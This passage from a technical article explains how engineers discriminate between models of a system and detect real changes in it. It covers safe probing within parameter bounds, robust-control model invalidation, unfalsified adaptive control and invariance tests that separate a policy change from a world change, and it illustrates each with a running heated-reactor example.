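An engineer with particular candidate models can instead look for the input on which the models' predictions differ most. The statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov developed this idea for fixed experiments as T-optimality. They assume one model is true and choose the inputs that leave the rival model with the largest squared error. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to systems that evolve over time.

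The algorithm fits both candidate models to the existing data. It then computes the input signal that maximizes the squared difference between their predicted outputs, minus penalties for extreme inputs and for repeating earlier signals. The experimenter applies this signal to the real system, and the algorithm refits both models and designs the next signal. The cycle repeats until one model clearly predicts better. Without refitting, a model of the right kind could predict worse than a wrong one because its parameters were badly fitted. With more than two candidates, the algorithm compares them in pairs, eliminating the worse model each time until one remains.

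Pagnier and colleagues applied the method to opsins, which are light-sensitive proteins. The experimenter controls only the brightness of the light and measures only the current through the cell, so several models can fit the same recording. The team reports that the method distinguished the candidate models both in simulation and in a laboratory experiment. But it can only rank the models it is given, and the team expects it to work if at least one of those models is about as complex as the real system.

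For the reactor, the two models' predictions differ by 0.5(x + u), and normal control keeps x + u at exactly zero. Among inputs of a given size, the most informative one has the same sign as *x*. It therefore heats the reactor when the reactor is already too hot, which is the opposite of what the controller is meant to do.

### Probing within safety limits

The gatekeeper framework of Naveed and colleagues allows a probe only if the system has a verified way back to safety. They designed it for robots such as drones whose air resistance is uncertain. The planner starts with a set that is known to contain the true parameters and with a known limit on outside disturbances. At each planning step, it does the following:

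1. It computes a backup trajectory with a "tube" around it, which the robot will not leave for any parameters in the set and any disturbance within the limit.
2. It generates informative manoeuvres of different lengths, each of which ends on the backup trajectory.
3. It builds a tube around each manoeuvre, and discards the manoeuvre if the tube leaves the safe region or if the total cost would exceed a budget.
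4. It carries out the remaining manoeuvre that should shrink the parameter set fastest, or stays on the backup if none remains.
5. It removes from the set all parameters that the new measurements contradict, and plans again with the smaller set.

In the reactor example, each test makes a larger one safe. Suppose the noise never exceeds 1 degree, the temperature must stay within 6 degrees of its target, and the engineer knows only that *b* lies between 0 and 4. Starting at the target temperature, she can safely add a pulse of 1.25 units, because even with *b* = 4 the reactor would warm by at most 6 degrees, including noise. If the noise happens to be zero, the real reactor warms by 1.25 degrees, which is possible only if *b* lies between 0.2 and 1.8. Because *b* is now known to be at most 1.8, she can safely use a pulse of nearly 2.8 units once the reactor is back at its target. If the noise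 is again zero, the second test narrows the range to about 0.64 to 1.36, which rules out the model's value of 0.5.

If the noise is less favorable, she may need more pulses. Naveed and colleagues show that two sets of parameters may remain indistinguishable if their predictions never differ by more than twice the noise limit. Only a pulse above 4 units is certain to distinguish the reactor's two models in a single hour.

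Naveed and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and within its budget if the parameters and disturbances are within the assumed limits, the robot stays inside its tubes, and planning with a smaller parameter set never increases the cost. In a simulated drone flight, the method narrowed the range of the drag coefficient by 88% and finished the mission at 82.5% of the baseline's cost. With two unknown coefficients, the ranges shrank by 34% and 89%. The planner rejected many manoeuvres because the drone was flying in a narrow corridor. The baseline never updated its parameter set, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from probing and how much the drone could have gained by learning from ordinary flight data.

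The 2026 version by Naveed and colleagues also covers cases where no backup with a guaranteed tube is available, such as a racing car with uncertain tyre grip. The planner simulates manoeuvres with randomly drawn parameters and disturbances, and accepts one only if it is safe with a required probability. That probability is relative to the distribution the planner draws from and is not a measured accident rate. The budget in this version limits the predicted cost of exploring, so the actual cost may be higher.

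Liu and Khosravi aim to start without any informative data. They describe the initial uncertainty by a normal distribution over the parameters and use it to build a set that contains the true values with high probability. The controller may apply only inputs that keep the predicted output within its limits for every parameter value in that set. As data arrive, the set can only shrink, and larger inputs become permissible. They prove that if the controller can find a permissible input at the start, it can always find one later. In a small simulated example, their approximate optimization took 0.26 seconds per decision on average, compared with 26.64 seconds for the original.

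Their method assumes that the system is stable without control. An engineer who trusts the wrong reactor model, with *a* = 0.9, would think the reactor meets this assumption, but its true *a* is 1.4. She could avoid this mistake by leaving the controller on and treating the reactor and controller together as the system to learn about. She already knows from the log that this combination is stable, and she can work out *b* from its response to the probe.

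### The circle in judging a probe's safety

An engineer who uses the model under test to judge whether a probe is safe can approve one that isn't. The wrong reactor model predicts half of the warming that a pulse causes. With the limit of 6 degrees and noise of up to 1 degree, the engineer would use it to approve a pulse of 10 units, which could warm the real reactor by 11 degrees. The model also predicts that lowering the gain to 0.8 would raise the running cost by 2.4%, when the true figure is 20%.

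The methods above avoid this circularity by starting from bounds that don't depend on the model under test. If the engineer knows from the jacket's power rating that *b* can't exceed 1.2, she will allow at most about 4.2 units, and the real reactor will warm by at most 5.2 degrees. If she wrongly assumes an upper bound of 0.8, she will allow 6.25 units, and the reactor may exceed its limit. She can't detect this error from the log in advance, because data logged at a fixed gain don't determine *b*.

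A wide bound is safer but makes the early probes smaller and the learning slower. Gatekeeper needs bounds on the parameters and disturbances, and a known form for the equations. Liu and Khosravi's method needs a correct prior distribution and noise level, while Nguyen and Huynh's needs a correct list of possible faults. DARLING has no such bounds and no safety check, so its random episodes suit only environments where no action does serious harm.

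Even a correct bound can become wrong later. Both the gatekeeper planners and Liu and Khosravi's controller only shrink their parameter sets, on the assumption that the true values stay constant. If a tyre loses grip after the planner has ruled out low values, the true value lies outside the set, and the planner will keep approving manoeuvres that are no longer safe. An engineer who expects such drift would have to widen the set over time at an assumed maximum rate of change, and couldn't confirm that rate from the records of a system that isn't probing, either.

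## How do robust-control methods rule out models and controllers from measurements?

The safe probing methods above rely on bounds that the engineer assumes in advance, such as a limit on the disturbance. Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs a controller to work for every plant within such bounds. The engineer assumes a nominal model, a range of errors around it, and a limit on the disturbance. The guarantee covers the real plant only if that plant belongs to the assumed set, so engineers developed tests of whether a record of measurements is compatible with the set as a whole. Some of them later applied the same idea directly to controllers, without a model of the plant.

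### The feasibility problem

A model of this kind specifies which next states are possible, without assigning them probabilities. A record refutes the model if no allowed disturbance could have produced that record. Engineers call this test model invalidation because an experiment can refute a model but can't show that it is right.

For the reactor, with δ as the limit on the disturbance, the test is to find values of *a* and *b* in their allowed ranges, and disturbances w₁, …, w_N, such that in every hour *t*

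x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t and |w_t| ≤ δ

If a solution exists, the model is unfalsified. If none exists, the record refutes the whole set.

Roy Smith and John Doyle introduced this problem to robust control, using measurements at separate frequencies. In *A time-domain approach to model validation* (1994), Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues then worked directly with inputs and outputs recorded over time and developed algorithms that run in reasonable time.

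Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, contrast model invalidation with ordinary model fitting. Fitting finds the parameters that best match the data, with some error left over. In invalidation, the parameters can take any values in the allowed range, but the model and its disturbances must reproduce the data exactly.

### One hour in the reactor

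Suppose the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 degrees, the thermometer is exact, and the reactor is 1 degree above its target. As before, *a* and *b* are 1.4 and 1.0 in the real reactor, and 0.9 and 0.5 in the engineer's model.

| Heat input *u* | Next deviation in the real reactor | Next deviation the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.55 to 0.75 |

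With the usual controller, *u* is −1 and the two ranges coincide, so no measurement can refute the model. When *u* is −0.5, the predictions differ by 0.25, so the ranges don't overlap and a single measurement refutes the model whatever the disturbance was.

### Why feedback doesn't bias the test

If the model and the disturbance limit are both correct, the disturbances that occurred solve the feasibility problem, so the model passes the test. This holds whatever policy chose the inputs. Dullerud and Smith apply the algorithms to data from feedback systems in *Validation of model sets*.

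The engineer can also check after every hour, change the controller in response to the data, or test only the worst day of the month. These choices would invalidate an ordinary statistical test, but they are allowed here because the true disturbances explain every stretch of the record. Wind that lasts all afternoon causes no trouble either, since the limit doesn't require disturbances to be independent from hour to hour.

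However, the disturbance must never exceed the limit. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, it exceeds 0.1 degrees in about 4.6% of hours, and the test refutes a correct model within a day about two-thirds of the time.

The test still can't detect the self-confirming model at a gain of 1, and it can also miss an error that shows up in the data. Suppose the real disturbance never exceeds 0.04, the engineer still assumes a limit of 0.1, and she adds 0.1 units of heat every hour as a probe. The model's predictions are now 0.05 degrees too low on average, but the disturbance needed to reconcile it with the data never exceeds 0.09, so the test never rejects the model. A statistical test that averages the errors over a few days would reject it easily, but the feasibility test can't because its assumptions allow a constant disturbance of 0.05.

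### How much error to allow

An engineer who doubts her nominal model can allow a wider range of errors, but a wider range is harder to refute. The table shows this for the hour with *x* = 1 and *u* = −0.5, when both coefficients can differ from their nominal values by up to the same tolerance. The last column assumes that every disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely.

| Tolerance on *a* and *b* | Next deviation the set allows | Chance that the measurement refutes the set |
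|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 to 1.05 | 0% |

With the widest set, a verifier could also no longer prove that switching off the controller is safe, because the set includes plants with *a* = 1.1, whose deviations grow without control.

Several hours together can refute a set that no single hour can, provided that *a* and *b* stay constant. With the tolerance of 0.2 and a disturbance that happens to be zero, the hour at *u* = −0.5 ends at 0.9, which requires *a* − 0.5*b* to lie between 0.8 and 1.0. An ordinary hour at *u* = −1 ends at 0.4, which requires *a* − *b* to lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Many plants in the set meet one condition or the other, but only the plant with *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0.6 meets both, so one unusual action makes the ordinary records informative too.

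The engineer could instead keep the coefficients fixed and raise the disturbance limit until the model fits. Hühnerbein and colleagues study two ways to choose the limit. Their optimistic method finds the smallest limit that allows at least one disturbance sequence that explains the data. Their pessimistic method finds the smallest limit that allows every such sequence.

With an exact thermometer and fixed coefficients, only one sequence fits, and the two methods give the same result. If the thermometer can be off by 0.05 degrees, the disturbance in the hour at *u* = −0.5, with readings of 1 and 0.9, could be anywhere from 0.155 to 0.345. The optimistic limit is then 0.155 and the pessimistic one 0.345.

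Hühnerbein and colleagues prove that the optimistic limit can only stay the same or rise as data accumulate, because each new measurement adds a condition. The pessimistic limit can also fall, since new measurements may rule out some of the earlier explanations. It may not exist if the sensors measure too little, because arbitrarily large disturbances could then cancel out in the readings. The team tested both results on simulated data from a pendulum on a moving cart, using a deliberately varied force and a linear model of this nonlinear system. Both behaved as the theory predicts.

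Both limits apply to the recorded data and don't bound errors under another policy. At a gain of 1 with an exact thermometer, both methods give the wrong model a limit of at most 0.1 degrees, but its prediction would be 0.5 degrees too low if the engineer switched off the controller at *x* = 1.

### Testing without equations

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) starts from noisy samples of a system and a limit *L*, called a Lipschitz constant, on how steeply the system's next output can change with its recent outputs. If a deviation of 1 degree was followed an hour later by one of 0.4 degrees and *L* is 2, a deviation of 1.1 degrees must be followed by one between 0.2 and 0.6 degrees, plus an allowance for noise. Each sample gives such a range at every point, and the unknown function must lie between the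 largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. The method rejects the hypothesis that a new record came from the same system if no sequence of outputs within these bounds and the noise limits is consistent with the record.

They tested this on a simulated swarm of three vehicles. The samples came from vehicles steering towards the centre of the swarm, and the new records from vehicles steering away from it. With the smallest data sets, none of the 20 new records refuted the wrong hypothesis. More records refuted it as the number of samples grew towards 208. Using only some of the samples made the calculation faster but the test weaker. Vehicles with either intention obey the same physical equations, but the unknown function includes their steering rule, so the test refutes a hypothesis about their policy.

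When *L* is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from the steepest change in the samples. They cite a learning-theory result that about 60 samples are enough to keep the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. That result applies to new points drawn from the same distribution as the samples. If another policy takes the system to a region where the function is steeper, the estimate is too small and the bounds too tight, so the test may refute a correct hypothesis.

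### Ruling out patient models during anaesthesia

Removing models can improve a controller, as in closed-loop anaesthesia, where a machine adjusts the infusion of propofol, an anaesthetic, according to a measure of how deeply unconscious the patient is. Propofol also lowers blood pressure, by an amount that differs between patients. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) describes this uncertainty with ten models, each fitted to a different at-risk patient. The safety system permits only infusions that keep blood pressure within its limit under all ten models.

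The system drops a model when the measured fall in blood pressure differs from the model's prediction by more than 17% of the patient's normal pressure. Yousefi and colleagues chose 17% because it was the largest error that any of the ten models made for its own patient. Blood pressure measurements don't vary enough to identify the right model, but clinical records showed that measurements from the first few minutes can rule out the outliers. If a sensor fails, the system has no measurements to compare with the predictions, so it keeps all its models, which is safe.

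They compared three safety systems in simulations based on nine of these patients, counting anaesthesia as successfully induced if the depth index fell below 60 and stayed there for more than 30 seconds.

| Safety system, with blood pressure allowed to fall by up to 50% | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the patient's exact model (unrealistic) | Induction succeeds for all |
| Protects against all models in the set | Induction fails for most |
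| Drops models that the measurements contradict | Induction succeeds for all |

With limits of 30% or 40%, induction failed for some patients even when the system had their exact models, so no test of the models could have prevented those failures.

The guarantee assumes that the patient's true model is in the set. It always was in the simulations, but a new patient could differ from her best model by more than 17%. The system also assumes that the machine has already removed faulty readings. Otherwise, a false reading could rule out the cautious model that was protecting the patient and so allow a higher infusion. Yousefi and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

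### Testing a controller without a model

Michael Safonov and T.-C. Tsao proposed applying the test to controllers instead of plant models, and called this unfalsified control. In *Publications, Reports and Other Links*, Safonov recommends criteria that an engineer can compute directly from sensor outputs and actuator inputs, and advises against criteria based on noise models or other prior beliefs.

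The method has to judge a controller that wasn't running when the data came in. It does so by asking what target would have made that controller produce exactly the recorded inputs, given the recorded outputs. Engineers call this target the fictitious reference signal. For a controller u = k(r − x), where *r* is the target temperature relative to its usual level, it is

r̃ = x + u/k

The engineer then checks whether the candidate would have met the performance specification with r̃ as its target. If not, the data falsify the candidate.

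Suppose the reactor runs at a gain of 1, there is no disturbance, and the owner asks for a temperature 1 degree above the usual level. The reactor settles 1.67 degrees above it with a heat input of −0.67. (A controller of this simple kind usually misses its target by a fixed amount.) The specification says that the error may not be larger than the target itself. From this one pair of numbers, the engineer can score any gain:

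| Candidate gain | Fictitious target | Error | Verdict | True behaviour in the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.67 | 3.33 | Falsified | Unstable |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | Falsified | Stable, but settles at five times the target |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Unfalsified | Stable |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | Unfalsified | Stable |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.22 | Unfalsified | Unstable |

The engineer correctly rejected two gains without trying them or using *a* or *b*. But the gain of 3, which has the smallest error, would destabilise the reactor, making deviations alternate in sign and grow by 60% every hour. The error does not reflect this because a steady record contains no information about such oscillations.

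### Switching between candidates

A supervisor can run this test continuously and switch controllers when the data count against the current one. It gives each candidate a cost that never falls:

V(τ) = max over t ≤ τ of [ Σ (u² + (r̃ − x)²) ] / [ Σ r̃² + α ]

The sums run over all hours up to *t*, and α is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. A high cost means that, relative to its target, the candidate would have needed large inputs or made large errors. The supervisor keeps the current controller until its cost exceeds the lowest cost by more than a small margin ε, then switches to the candidate with the lowest cost. It never permanently discards a candidate.

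*Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* (Wang, Paul and colleagues, 2005) proves when this is enough to stabilise an unknown plant. The proof requires cost detectability, which means that once switching stops, the final controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the recorded data are consistent with a stable system. If the data show instability, that controller's cost therefore grows without bound.

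The cost above has this property if every candidate has a stable formula for its fictitious target that uses only past data. With an unstable formula, the fictitious target could grow as fast as the runaway temperature, and the ratio would stay small while the plant went out of control. Wang and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary for linear controllers that don't change over time.

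Their theorem needs only one more assumption, that at least one candidate stabilises the plant. That candidate's cost never exceeds some ceiling *M*. When the supervisor drops a controller, that controller's cost is at least ε above the lowest one, and the supervisor can select it again only after the lowest cost has risen to that level. The lowest cost therefore rises by at least ε between two selections of the same controller. Since it can't exceed *M*, each controller can be selected only a limited number of times, and switching eventually stops. The final cost is bounded, so by cost detectability the system is stable.

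The plant may be nonlinear, unstable or of unknown order. Earlier methods that made equally weak assumptions tried the candidate controllers in a fixed sequence, which could take a long time and disturb the plant badly.

### The Dehghani-Anderson-Lanzon objection

The theorem guarantees that the supervisor eventually settles on a controller that keeps the plant stable, but not that it will avoid connecting a destabilising one first. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, show that the supervisor can replace a good controller with a bad one and leave the bad one connected for a long time.

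For example, suppose the candidate gains for the reactor are 1 and 0.2, the gain of 1 is in use, the target is 0, α = 1 and there is no disturbance. The reactor starts 2 degrees too hot, so the controller sets *u* to −2. For the gain of 1, the fictitious target is 0, the same as the true target, and the cost is (4 + 4)/1 = 8. For the gain of 0.2, the fictitious target is 2 − 10 = −8, and the cost is (4 + 100)/(64 + 1) = 1.6.

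The supervisor therefore switches to the gain of 0.2, under which deviations grow by 20% every hour. The good controller has a high cost because it corrected a deviation that its target didn't explain, while the bad controller's fictitious target accounts for the whole deviation. The bad controller runs for 16 hours before its cost exceeds 8, and by then the reactor is about 12 degrees too hot. The supervisor then returns to the gain of 1 and stays there, as the theorem guarantees.

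Dehghani and colleagues simulated a similar unstable plant with one stabilising gain of 2 and one destabilising gain of 0.5. They began with the stabilising gain and allowed a switch every 5 seconds.

| Initial state | Seconds with the destabilising gain connected | Largest control signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 54.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 | 1,228,000 |

Allowing more frequent switches didn't reliably help, though from an initial state of 0, letting the supervisor switch every tenth of a second instead of every second reduced the total time the destabilising gain was connected from 7 seconds to 2.5.

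They also prove that the cost of a destabilising candidate can stay bounded while another controller is running. The supervisor may therefore not detect the danger until it connects the candidate, and no single bound on the time this takes holds for all initial states.

Dehghani and colleagues note that these results don't contradict the stability theorem. They also doubt that any other adaptive method would do better with so little prior information, and point out that engineers usually know something about the plant. An engineer has to know something to be confident that one of her candidates stabilises the plant. If she knew that the reactor's *a* was at least 1.3 and its *b* at most 1.2, she could leave the gain of 0.2 off the list, because the factor would be at least 1.3 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.06, which exceeds 1.

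### Replies to the objection

Jin, Chang and Safonov responded in 2011 with two changes, described in *A Fading Memory Data-Driven Algorithm for Controller Switching*. First, old data gradually lose weight in the cost, so a long stable record no longer hides a recent instability. Second, the supervisor switches only when the current controller's cost exceeds a threshold, rather than whenever another candidate has a lower cost. It raises the threshold after every switch, so the threshold soon becomes high enough that a good controller stays connected.

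In a discrete-time version of the Dehghani example, the old algorithm connected the destabilising controller many times before settling after about 25 seconds, and the control signal reached about 400. The new algorithm kept the signal below about 15 and connected the destabilising controller for less time.

The fading weights help most when the plant changes. In another simulation, Jin, Chang and Safonov reversed the effect of the input after 1,000 to 8,000 time steps, so the stabilising controller became destabilising. With the old cost function, the output peaked noticeably higher when the plant had run longer before the change, but with the new one the peak hardly depended on that time.

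The system is provably stable for any bounded target signal if at least one candidate controller stabilises the plant. If the plant changes, it must do so slowly or rarely enough for the supervisor to find a new controller. With many candidates, the search can be slow because the supervisor may have to try all of them.

Jin, Chang and Safonov say their algorithm reduces the problem. The supervisor can still connect a destabilising controller, and it can't reject that controller until the output or the control signal has grown enough to push the cost over the threshold. Some surge is therefore unavoidable, and its height depends on the cost function and the threshold. A lower threshold would reduce the surge but make the supervisor drop good controllers more often after an ordinary disturbance.

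## How can a test tell a change in the world from a change in the policy?

Switching or retuning a controller changes the recorded data even if the plant stays the same. A test of a world model therefore needs to respond to a change in the transition mechanism but not to a change in the policy alone.

### What each kind of change affects

The probability that a log contains state *s*, then action *a*, then next state *s'* is a product of three factors:

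p(s, a, s') = d(s) × π(a|s) × P(s'|s,a)

Here *d(s)* is the share of time the system spends in state *s*, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action *a* there, and P(s'|s,a) is the transition mechanism. An engineer can change the policy without changing the mechanism, and corrosion can do the reverse. The policy and the mechanism together produce *d(s)*, so a change in either usually shifts it.

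In the reactor, where *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 1.0, a deviation shrinks each hour to 0.4 of its size at a gain of 1 and to 0.6 at a gain of 0.8. The temperature variance equals the noise variance divided by 1 minus the square of that fraction, so lowering the gain raises the temperature variance from 1.19 to 1.56 times the noise variance.

| What happens | Temperature variance | Policy | Transition mechanism |
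|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer lowers the gain from 1 to 0.8 | 1.19 → 1.56 | changes | same |
| *a* drifts from 1.4 to 1.6 at a gain of 1 | 1.19 → 1.56 | same | changes |
| *a* drifts from 1.4 to 1.2 and the engineer lowers the gain to 0.8 | stays at 1.19 | changes | changes |
| *a* and *b* drift from 0.9 and 0.5 to 1.4 and 1.0 at a gain of 1 | stays at 1.19 | same | changes |

A detector that monitors only the temperature can't distinguish the lower gain from the drift to 1.6, because both produce temperature series with the same distribution. Suppose it raises an alarm when the weekly average of the squared deviation exceeds a threshold, set so that normal running at a gain of 1 triggers an alarm one week in twenty. After the engineer lowers the gain, it will raise an alarm in about two weeks out of three, although nothing in the reactor has changed. It will also miss both changes that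 leave the variance at 1.19.

Some detectors use only states and therefore need a fixed policy. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, treat each run as a string of states. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a recent run into an older one, and take a rising count as a sign that the environment has changed. They point out that new behaviour suggests a changed environment when the policy is unchanged. DARLING's random episodes meet this condition because they all use the same policy.

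*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into the starting state, the observation, the policy's implementation, the transition and the reward. It defines a distributional shift as a change in at least one of the mechanisms that generate these, so a system that visits different states only because it has learned a new policy hasn't undergone a shift. The definition does include changes in how the same policy runs, such as running it at lower numerical precision. An engineer can check for such changes by recomputing what the policy should have done in each logged state.

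### Why the mechanism stays the same under a new policy

The policy affects the next state only through the action. If the reactor is 1 degree above its target and the jacket input is −0.8, the next deviation will be 0.6 degrees plus noise, whether the input came from a controller, an operator or a coin toss.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) states the general principle. If a set of variables contains all the direct causes of a target, the distribution of the target given those variables stays the same under any intervention except one on the target itself. For the reactor, the target is the next temperature and its direct causes are the present temperature and the jacket input. Economists call a closely related property of an estimated relation "super exogeneity". The principle doesn't cover environments whose inhabitants react to the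 policy itself, like competitors who adapt to a firm's pricing rule.

### The invariance test

The engineer can test whether the next state depends on the policy or the period once she has accounted for the state and the action. She gives each hour a label *z*, which is 0 before the date in question and 1 after it, and fits

x' = a x + b u + z (c + α x + β u) + e

If the mechanism hasn't changed, *c*, α and β are all zero. The Chow test of 1960, a standard tool for this, checks the regression coefficients and the noise variance together. With a neural world model, she can train one version with the label and one without, and see whether the label improves predictions on new data. The label can also mark the policy in use instead of the period.

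As with other tests, an adaptive policy makes the false-alarm rate harder to calculate. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) addresses this with a test of whether the distribution of a response, given the context and the treatment, is the same at every time step. One version treats a whole episode as a single step.

The four possible combinations of changes should affect the records as follows:

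| | World unchanged | World changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy unchanged** | States and relation stay the same | The relation changes, and usually the states too, unless the change is dormant |
| **Policy changed** | States and actions change, and the relation stays the same | All of them can change |

If the log contains every direct cause of the outcome and the inputs vary enough, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome means that the world has changed, whether or not the policy also changed. An engineer can rarely be sure that both conditions hold, and when the policy and the world may have changed on the same day, the records often have more than one explanation.

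### A policy and a world that change on the same day

Suppose the engineer runs the reactor for some months at a gain of 1 and then for some months at 0.8, without probing, and measures factors of 0.4 and 0.6. A constant reactor with *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 1.0 fits both factors. A reactor with *b* = 0.5 whose *a* rose from 0.9 to 1.0 on the day she changed the gain also fits them. The invariance test can't distinguish these cases, because *u* is a fixed multiple of *x* in each period. It will never reject a constant reactor on such a log, since the two measured factors always determine one pair of values for *a* and *b*.

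An engineer who trusts the wrong model, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, will predict a factor of 0.5 at the new gain. When she measures 0.6, she will probably conclude that the reactor has drifted, even though her model was wrong all along.

There are two ways she could find out whether the reactor has drifted. She could add random probes with half the noise's standard deviation and, after 400 hours, estimate *b* with a standard error of about 0.1. Or she could return to a gain of 1, where the factor would again be 0.4 if the reactor were constant and 0.5 if it had drifted. By the evidence formula used above, she would need about 500 hours to tell these apart at odds of 20 to 1.

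Returning to the old gain once doesn't rule out coincidence, because the world may change again on the same day. It is safer to switch policies at random, for instance by tossing a coin each morning to choose between the two gains. Over 20 days, the chance that the tosses exactly match a given before-and-after split is about one in half a million.

Random alternation also deals with gradual change. If fouling raises *a* by 0.005 a day and the gain is changed after ten days, *a* will average 0.05 higher over the next ten days, and the rise will look like an effect of the new gain. When the gains alternate at random, the drift affects both equally on average.

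The engineer can then keep a separate running likelihood ratio for each gain. If her model was always wrong about the jacket, the evidence against the model grows from the start on days at 0.8 and never grows on days at 1. If *a* drifts, the evidence starts to grow at both gains at about the same date.

Technology companies do something similar in A/B tests. According to *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they use these tests widely to compare a new policy with a standard one during deployment. They can give different users different policies at the same time, but a single reactor has to alternate between policies. A related design, checkerboard detection, alternates predictions instead of controllers to find out whether the predictions alter the outcomes they predict.

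By the figures given earlier, alternation would raise the reactor's running cost by about 10% if a gain of 0.8 were used on half the days. The effect of one day's policy may also last into the next, for example if heavier use of the jacket leaves deposits on it. Longer blocks reduce this problem but leave the engineer with fewer independent coin tosses.

### Hidden variables

The invariance test can fail badly if the policy responds to something that the log omits. Suppose a room is too cold, and each hour is windy with a probability of one half, independently of other hours. The log doesn't record the wind. These are the probabilities that the room will be warm an hour later:

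| Heater | Calm hour | Windy hour |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The heater raises the chance of a warm room by 0.3 in either kind of weather. At first, the owner looks out of the window and sets the heater to high in 90% of windy hours and 10% of calm ones. Later she installs a timer that picks high or low at random. The log, which contains only the heater setting and the outcome, shows the following:

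| Heater | Warm an hour later, owner decides | Warm an hour later, timer decides |
|---|---|---|
| High | 54% | 70% |
| Low | 56% | 40% |

Under the owner's policy, 90% of the hours at the high setting are windy, so the heater seems useless. Under the timer, only half are windy. With 200 hours at the high setting from each period, an ordinary 5% test would indicate about nine times out of ten that the relation had changed, even though the mechanism in the first table stayed the same.

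World models that predict only part of what a system observes have the same problem. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that the observations such a model leaves out can confound it and lead to incorrect planning. The policy uses those observations to choose its actions, but the model has no access to them, so it stops being reliable when the policy changes (*Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey). Conditioning the model on a variable that blocks the confounding path fixes this. In the room example, the engineer could log the wind or whatever else the owner reacted to.

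A hidden variable can make a change in the policy look like a change in the world, even if nobody reacts to the variable directly. Suppose that in the room with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, half of each hour's noise carries over into the next. A regression of each deviation on the previous one gives 0.889 at a gain of 0.4, as calculated earlier, and 0.8 at a gain of 0.8. An engineer who knows that *b* is 0.5 will compute an *a* of 1.09 at the first gain and 1.20 at the second, although the true value is 0.9 at both. The estimate changes because the present temperature contains information about the wind, and the amount of information depends on the gain.

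In this case, adding the previous hour to the model solves the problem. The equation

x' = 1.4 x + 0.5 u − 0.45 x₋₁ − 0.25 u₋₁ + e

where *x₋₁* and *u₋₁* are the previous hour's values and *e* is now independent from hour to hour, holds at any gain. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, provide a test of whether a recorded state is complete in this sense, meaning that earlier states and actions add nothing to the prediction once the current ones are known. An engineer could run it before blaming the world for a rejected invariance test. It would detect the persistent wind, but it would miss the wind that only the owner sees, because that wind is independent from hour to hour and earlier records contain no information about it.

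Randomly alternating between policies helps with both kinds of hidden variable, because the apparent change then starts and stops as the policy switches. This rules out an unrelated change in the world, but the engineer still has to find out which variable is missing or whether the environment actually reacts to the policy.

### Changes in the measurements

A faulty sensor can look like a change in the world. Suppose the reactor's thermometer starts to show only half of every deviation. The logged temperatures then follow x' = 1.4x + 0.5u plus noise, exactly as if the jacket had lost half its strength. The invariance test correctly detects a new relation, but the engineer should repair the thermometer, not the jacket.

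Wibowo and colleagues construct a case where a sensor change completely hides a change in where an agent starts. At first, the agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, the agent starts on the left 30% of the time, but the camera now mirrors the image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so nothing looks different until it moves. They leave identifying an unknown source of change from observed data to future work.

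Correcting for the wrong source of change can make an estimate worse than not correcting. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimated the accuracy of a program that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble current ones, assumes that users' behaviour has changed. When their behaviour had changed, the weighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a failed database join had instead set activity records to zero, weighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change by 0.09.

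### Using invariance to find causes

Invariant causal prediction applies the same test to every subset of the candidate causes, checking whether the target has the same relation to that subset in all environments. It then reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the true causes form an invariant set, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported variable is a true cause.

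The reactor's change of gain from 1 to 0.8 helps this method identify the causes. With temperature as the only predictor, the coefficient moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and with the jacket input alone, it moves from −0.4 to −0.75, so both subsets fail if the log is long enough. The two variables together pass, so the method reports both as causes. If the gain had stayed at 1, either variable alone would have passed, and because these two subsets share no variable, the method would have reported no causes.

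The original version, published in 2016, requires the analyst to know which data come from which environment. For data in time order, Pfister and colleagues drop this requirement and look for relations that hold throughout the record. They warn that estimating the change dates first and then applying the original method can lose its guarantee or reduce its statistical power. They also show that the Chow test is slower than necessary at detecting changes in the coefficients, and propose testing the coefficients and the noise variance separately.

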